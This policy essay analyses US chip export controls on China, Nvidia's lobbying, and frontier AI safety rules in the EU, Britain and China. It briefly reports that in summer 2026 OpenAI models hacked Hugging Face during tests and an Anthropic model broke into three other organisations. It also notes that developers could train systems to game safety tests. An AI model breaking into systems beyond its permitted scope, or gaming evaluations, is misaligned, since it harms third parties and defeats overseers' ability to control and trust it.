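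Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that legislators might add three chip measures to the annual defence bill. One, the AI Overwatch Act, was introduced to let Congress review and block chip sales. Another, the Match Act, would press allied countries to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. The bill's negotiated text, released on December 8, contains all three measures, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written summary of other outlets' reports. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

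### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang argues that America benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. Engineers who learn Nvidia's software write programs for Nvidia's chips, which makes it expensive for their employers to switch to other chips. He also warns that restrictions could give Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, a protected home market to grow in (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Huang accepts that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and be able to buy more of them than anyone else.

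The events of 2026 count against the argument about Huawei. The United States offered China a much better chip, and Beijing still limited purchases to protect its own industry. The controls probably strengthened Beijing's view that it could not depend on American suppliers, as Nvidia could argue, but China was already trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022. Loosening the controls now may therefore not win back much of the market.

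Another argument is that sales to China pay for research. The Cairo Review puts the cost of disrupting the semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects smaller research budgets to slow innovation over the next decade. This is a serious concern for companies with spare capacity. The argument is weaker for Nvidia while TSMC's most advanced production lines are full, because Nvidia can probably use the same capacity to make chips for other customers. If demand from those customers fell, Nvidia's research budget would depend much more on sales to China.

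### The case for controls

Supporters of controls want to preserve America's largest advantage over China, its computing power. Amodei opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and needs chips, so it would benefit commercially from the policy. The controls therefore divide the AI industry, setting a chip seller against one of its large users.

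The evidence on Chinese production mostly supports Amodei. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. By May 2026, BIS had approved more than four times as many American chips for sale to China. Chinese production has presumably grown since Kessler gave that figure. James reports that domestic chips are taking over the Chinese market, but Chinese suppliers can have a large share of the market even when it is short of chips. If they could make enough chips for training, Beijing would have had no bottleneck to ease.

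China still makes almost none of its own advanced lithography machines, so controls on equipment may limit Huawei more than controls on Nvidia's chips do. Equipment controls also avoid Huang's objection, because they make it harder for Huawei to supply the market that Nvidia leaves.

Despite export controls, Chinese developers have made models that are only months behind the best American ones. The controls have not produced a large American lead, but without them the gap might have been smaller or gone.

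### "The LLM Mirage"

Gupta and Reddie, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, think the controls measure the wrong thing. They use the term "LLM Mirage" for the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute is behind it. Officials wanted to prevent weaponisation but never defined it, so restricting compute, which is easy to count, became the goal. Without an agreed harm to test rules against, companies and officials could present arguments about competitiveness as arguments about security.

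Compute may be a poor measure of weaponisation for two reasons. First, Chinese companies trained strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with export controls. Second, some military systems need very little compute. Ukraine uses models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. The Chinese dataset Zhousidun was made for training small models to find radar and missile components on American destroyers.

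Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponisation by an AI system's intended use or its "objective immediate capability" to cause harm or give an advantage in conflict. Evaluators independent of the companies would continually test what different combinations of data, algorithms and chips can do, and BIS would adjust its limits to match. If the tests showed that mid-range chips were enough to automate the discovery of software flaws, for example, BIS would restrict those chips too.

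The examples show that chip controls cannot keep China from building AI weapons. They are weaker evidence against controls meant to slow China's progress on the most capable general models, which still take a great deal of compute and have the strongest cyber abilities. DeepSeek is also an ambiguous example, because it used chips with slower connections, which the 2022 rule allowed but the 2023 rule did not.

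The paper has less evidence that economic interests distorted the controls. Its evidence is the order of events and the Commerce Department's stated reasons for dropping the diffusion rule, which were about industry and diplomacy rather than misuse. Those reasons show what officials were willing to say publicly, but not who persuaded them. The paper also argues that compute-based rules give the owners of AI infrastructure more influence over policy. That argument fits cloud companies and large developers better than Nvidia, whose sales the rules restrict.

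A better definition might not have changed the outcome. Trump could have approved H200 sales even if a test had shown that the chip helped with cyberattacks, although he would have had to justify the decision despite that result. Gupta and Reddie's own definition includes psychological harm and any "asymmetric advantage in conflict", so companies and officials would also have plenty to negotiate over. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers could train their systems to do well on the tests, and that people with privileged access could influence the tests.

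### Why did the controls loosen?

If security always overrode commerce, BIS would presumably have kept the controls tight. But officials may also have been bargaining with China, or have come to believe that selling some chips was safer than refusing. Each explanation has some support:

| Decision | Industry influence | Trade bargaining | A changed view of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the diffusion rule, May 2025 | Officials cited burdens on companies | Officials cited harm to diplomacy | A new administration had taken office |
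| Resuming H20 sales, July 2025 | Nvidia had designed the chip for China | China had restricted exports of critical minerals | The H20 scores well below the original limit |
| Allowing H200 sales, December 2025 | Nvidia wanted access to the market | Trump had recently discussed chips with Xi | Blackwell chips stayed off limits |

The payments are hard to explain by security alone, because giving the US government a quarter of a chip's price does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military. But we cannot tell from the payments who wanted the sales, since they would make sense whether Nvidia had sought permission and Trump had asked for something in return, or Trump had already decided to allow the sales for diplomatic reasons.

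Nvidia's modest lobbying budget probably understates its influence, since Huang sits on the White House's AI advisory council and can speak to the president directly. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Huang testified that Trump called him twice while Huang was out of office. Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. The government evidently cared who ran the company, which fits the idea of structural power, but these contacts came almost a year after the H200 decision and so cannot have caused it.

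The administration was also divided. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) cites reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick differed over chip exports. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Their account suggests that the pressure came from above the licensing staff, but doesn't explain why. Internal memos from before December 2025 would be better evidence, particularly any that assessed the H200's security risks. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

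Nvidia's importance has not protected it from Congress. Senators of both parties criticized Huang, and the proposed laws would take some decisions away from an administration that has been friendly to the company. Market concentration may even have helped the senators, because legislators know whom to question when one company dominates a market.

### Keeping chips from a rival and making AI safer

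Export controls are binding, but they do not require anyone to test a model, report an incident or fix a dangerous flaw. They also depend on where the buyer is based rather than how careful it is, so a cautious Chinese developer needs a licence to buy H200s that a reckless American one can buy without one. If the Chinese developer gets half the chips it wanted, it may take longer to train its next model, but it may also cut safety tests to save compute.

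Controls can still make AI safer indirectly. A larger lead would give American developers more time for testing, if they used it that way, and fewer developers would be able to build the most dangerous models. The tracking that the Chip Security Act would require could also help inspectors verify a future agreement to limit training.

The Cairo Review argues that the controls have the opposite effect, because no global safety regime can work without China and the controls prevent China from joining one. This claim now looks too strong, since the two governments agreed to a regular AI dialogue in September 2026 while many of the controls were still in force. But Beijing has reason to distrust safety proposals from a government that is trying to slow its AI industry, and tracking chips to enforce the controls could make it more suspicious of tracking them under a safety agreement.

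Under the January 2026 rule, BIS considers whether Chinese buyers screen their own customers. To improve safety, it could also make licences conditional on large buyers testing their models for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. This would work only as long as Beijing allowed it and buyers wanted American chips enough to accept these conditions.

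## Do the same pressures limit safety rules in Europe, Britain and China?

The US government gets tax revenue and military technology from the companies its safety rules would cover, because most of them are American. The European Union and Britain buy most of their advanced AI from abroad, while China has its own developers but too few advanced chips. To see whether the American pattern holds elsewhere, it helps to compare who supplies each place's compute and models, what it wants from AI for its security, and what its rules cover.

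### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

European companies build few frontier models. France's Mistral is the best-known exception, and Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) shows in its title how much depends on that one company. European businesses also rent most of their computing power from American cloud companies. The EU's main security aim in AI is therefore "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on technology that a foreign government or company could withdraw.

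The EU nevertheless has the broadest binding rules of the three for frontier models. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

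The act presumes that the extra duties apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can lower this figure as algorithms improve, which the FRONTIER Act would not let American officials do.

### How two small companies helped weaken the act

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the act with broader duties for developers of general-purpose models, including checks on fundamental rights. Negotiators dropped most of these duties in December and kept strict ones only for models above the compute threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that two start-ups, Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, were decisive in this change.

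Mistral had 22 employees and was a few months old when it met the head of the European Commission's digital department. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models, and the German government adopted this position. France, Germany and Italy then jointly opposed the Parliament's version of the AI Act.

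Neither company had much market power. They were influential because French and German ministers feared depending on models from the dominant American companies, and the two start-ups offered a European alternative. The start-ups said the act would put them out of business. Concentration in a foreign industry can therefore weaken a safety rule by making its small domestic rivals politically valuable.

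The American companies benefited as well. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that many people involved noticed Microsoft and Google lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing it for them. In February 2024, two months after the deal on the act, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The timing is suspicious, but Mistral had its own reasons to oppose costly duties, and any small developer needs outside money and compute.

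Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that the companies "captured" the process seems too strong. France, Germany and Italy had proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for models, but their proposal failed. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final act "perfectly manageable", but a company would say that about a well-designed rule as well as a weak one.

### The code of practice

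The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them, and a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

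Companies lobbied hard over the code's wording. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential Meta paper that called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and argues that large technology companies succeeded in weakening the code. That may be true, but Meta evidently still thought the final version was too strict. The other companies had a practical reason to sign, since developers that sell to European customers must obey the act anyway, and following an approved method is simpler than defending one of their own.

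### Delays and American pressure

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify the act. Cooley, a law firm, explains the final version, which took effect in July 2026:

| Rule | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, as in hiring or education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
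| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

Businesses and member states had complained about the original timetable, reasonably, because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The delays helped hospitals, employers and their suppliers far more than they helped frontier developers. The omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by putting it in charge of most products that a developer builds on its own model. The largest AI companies therefore gained little from the package, which is surprising if they were behind it.

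The Trump administration also wanted weaker European rules. Its methods have included tariff threats, entry bans and investigations by embassies, according to Ifri (2026), a French research institute. *Thrown under the omnibus*, from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dismissed the omnibus and tied any cut in the 50% tariff on European steel and aluminium to weaker digital laws. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, answered that the bloc would "protect our tech sovereignty", according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025). ECFR argues that the EU's concessions only encouraged more demands.

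The EU has so far mostly resisted American pressure over its digital rules. *The New Containment Doctrine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the United States got six smaller economies, including Cambodia and El Salvador, to sign trade agreements with clauses against digital rules that discriminate against American companies. The EU refused to negotiate over its laws, which CSIS attributes to the size of the EU's market and its members' support for the rules.

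This is only moderate evidence that the AI Act could withstand the same pressure, because Washington mainly targeted two other EU laws, one on competition between large platforms and one on online content. A large fine for an AI company might change that focus. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the competition law in July 2026, Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports.

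### The first enforcement test

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so a developer with €40 billion in turnover could owe €1.2 billion. Before the change, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos (Pisonero Hernández, Agence Europe). From August 2, the AI Office could require access to models without waiting for developers to offer it.

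The AI Office has few people for the job. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for another 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, recommends concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. In this case, market concentration makes a regulator's work easier. The office can also draw on 60 independent scientists, who can alert it to a dangerous model by a simple majority vote, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

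The first serious cases concern the break-ins of summer 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during tests and an Anthropic model got into three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report of December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is assessing the replies.

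Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is disputed whether the act covers these incidents. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, calls this a structural gap because a model can do great damage before it reaches the market.

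But the Commission can cite Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from "development" as well as from release and use. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the act. The act's preamble partly supports this, because it exempts a company's internal use of a model from the duties only if that use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights.

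Suppose a developer already sells model A, and a test version of model B breaks into a hospital's servers. If B is an upgrade of A, the Commission can argue that the developer failed to manage the risks of developing a model it sells. If B is a separate project and the developer scraps it after the break-in, that argument is much weaker, even though the harm to the hospital is the same. Herbosch (2026) likewise argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

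The research exemption's stated purposes are scientific freedom and innovation, and neither security aims nor industry pressure obviously explains it. It would have looked harmless when legislators thought models caused trouble only after release. Security concerns have, if anything, helped the Commission's case for regulating. *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says* (Borak, 2026) reports that after the break-ins Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the act, presented it as protection against hostile actors.

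### Britain's missing bill

Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters and many good AI researchers, but an American company owns DeepMind, and the other leading developers are abroad. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim without naming a bill. More than two years later, Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) confirms.

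Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would focus on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or free speech. They announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day, and one with OpenAI followed in July. Both agreements were non-binding and dealt largely with using AI in public services and the economy. The government was therefore courting the companies as suppliers and investors while its institute tested their models.

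The renaming narrowed the range of risks the institute studied, but the institute kept its testers. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a ministerial answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*. Westminster Brief reports that a minister said in May that the institute was one of very few to have worked with all the frontier companies before release, including on Mythos.

All this depends on companies' goodwill. In 2024 a committee of MPs was worried by suggestions that companies had not given the institute their unreleased models as promised, Computer Weekly reported. The business committee made the same complaint in November 2026 and listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any legal power for officials to get access to a model, any duty on developers to report incidents, and any power to halt a dangerous release. It wants developers to have a legal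 duty to prevent harm.

British ministers have not settled on a position. A spokesperson said in September that existing law might not always be enough, according to *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go. That month ministers announced the measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) and proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill. The clause would give them wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

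On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his main worry was that Britain might lose access to the best models if it regulated. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. But not all of the security services' concerns favoured lighter rules. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become normal.

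Reynolds makes a serious argument in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) that a British law can achieve only so much because most frontier development happens in the United States and China. A British law cannot slow work in California, and a British hospital could be easier to hack if it lost access to a model that finds security flaws. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes his warning that regulating is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

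But OpenAI and Anthropic have faced binding duties in the EU since 2025 and still sell their models there. That is good evidence that they would accept similar duties in Britain, though the British market is much smaller. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, says Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain even if it has no power over how companies build the technology.

The fear that AISI would lose early access to models is more reasonable, because a developer might show an unfinished model to friendly researchers but withhold it from an agency that could fine it. Parliament could reduce this problem by keeping the institute separate from the regulator, as long as it also gave the institute a legal right to see models before release. Without that right, the institute has to worry about offending the companies it tests.

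### China's binding rules

China has strong developers of its own, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, and keeps most foreign chatbots out. It depends on other countries mainly for advanced chips, and US export controls limit its access to them. The government wants AI for economic growth and military strength, and also wants to control what people read and say.

The last aim has produced rules that bind companies more tightly than anything in Britain or at federal level in the United States:

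- Since March 2022, services whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to register them within ten working days of launch.
- Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow content rules. Those that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, in practice before launch.
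- Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data.

The assessment shows which risks matter most to officials. Under technical requirements published in 2024, a developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including undermining the state, discrimination, breaches of privacy and stealing business secrets. Human reviewers put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. To stop developers from making a model that refuses everything, the requirements cap refusals of harmless questions at 5%.

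A model could pass all these tests and still be able to escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. Official guidance from 2024 and 2025 discusses such dangers, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. But none of the three binding rules requires a developer to test for loss of control. The 2023 rules also do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, a wider gap than the EU's research exemption.

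Chinese officials also weigh safety against growth. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules required output to be true and accurate and gave companies three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. The final version, which the economic planning and science ministries also signed, only required companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy and dropped the three-month deadline. Possible explanations include industry complaints, officials' desire for China to catch up after ChatGPT, and the fact that no developer could have met the draft's standard. A general AI law was in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the plan for 2025.

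The Chinese state supports the industry directly, for example with a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) AI investment fund launched in January 2025. It also encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the army had built a military model from Meta's open-weight Llama. China's rules for public chatbots do not apply to such a system, so they leave out military AI, much as public rules in the United States and Europe do.

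### When a state can regulate despite depending on others

| | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Mostly American companies | Mostly American companies | Domestic data centres, with some American chips |
| Frontier models | Mostly American, plus Mistral | Mostly American | Domestic |
| Main security aims | Less dependence on foreign technology, protection from attack | Protection from attack, close ties with the United States | Political stability, military strength, self-sufficiency |
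| What rules cover in late 2026 | General-purpose models, with later deadlines for high-risk uses | General laws on data, products and online safety | Algorithms, public chatbots and labels |
| Binding frontier safety duties | Yes, but perhaps not during internal research | None | None specific to catastrophic risks in the main AI rules |
| Who can check | AI Office, with legal access to models | AISI, with the developer's consent | Cyberspace Administration, before launch |

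Safety rules can run into trouble even without large domestic AI companies. Britain has no frontier developer under its own control, and fear of losing foreign ones has held it back from regulating. The EU depends on American technology almost as much as Britain does but has imposed safety rules anyway, partly because its market is larger.

A company's threat to leave is believable only if complying would cost it more than the market is worth. Suppose a developer makes $1 billion a year in profit in the EU and $200 million in Britain. Testing that costs $25 million would not drive it out of either. A rule that required $400 million of changes would drive it out of Britain but not the EU. But if Britain copied an EU rule that the developer already obeyed, the extra cost would be close to zero, so the rule would give it no reason to leave. Britain could therefore regulate with less risk of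 losing developers by accepting the documents and test results they prepare for the EU, although a government outside the EU may be reluctant to copy its rules.

Market size offers less protection against a foreign government. American export controls took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, although no European rule was involved. The EU has some leverage because every maker of advanced chips needs ASML's machines. Using that leverage would require the Dutch government's help and would hurt one of Europe's most valuable companies, so it is more plausible as a deterrent than as a way to win a dispute over safety tests.

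China differs because its regulator can block a service or refuse to register it, and companies there cannot fund election campaigns or expect a court to overrule the party. The government has used that power to impose strict rules on content, which the leadership cares about, but it has not imposed equally strict rules on catastrophic risks because they would burden the companies the leadership is counting on to catch up with the United States.

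Open-weight models weaken both kinds of leverage. A developer that gives its model away may have no sales in Britain or the EU to lose, and a fine of 3% of turnover is small if the developer's turnover is small. The British committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release such models, which are cheap to adopt. The EU can still act against European businesses that build products on them.
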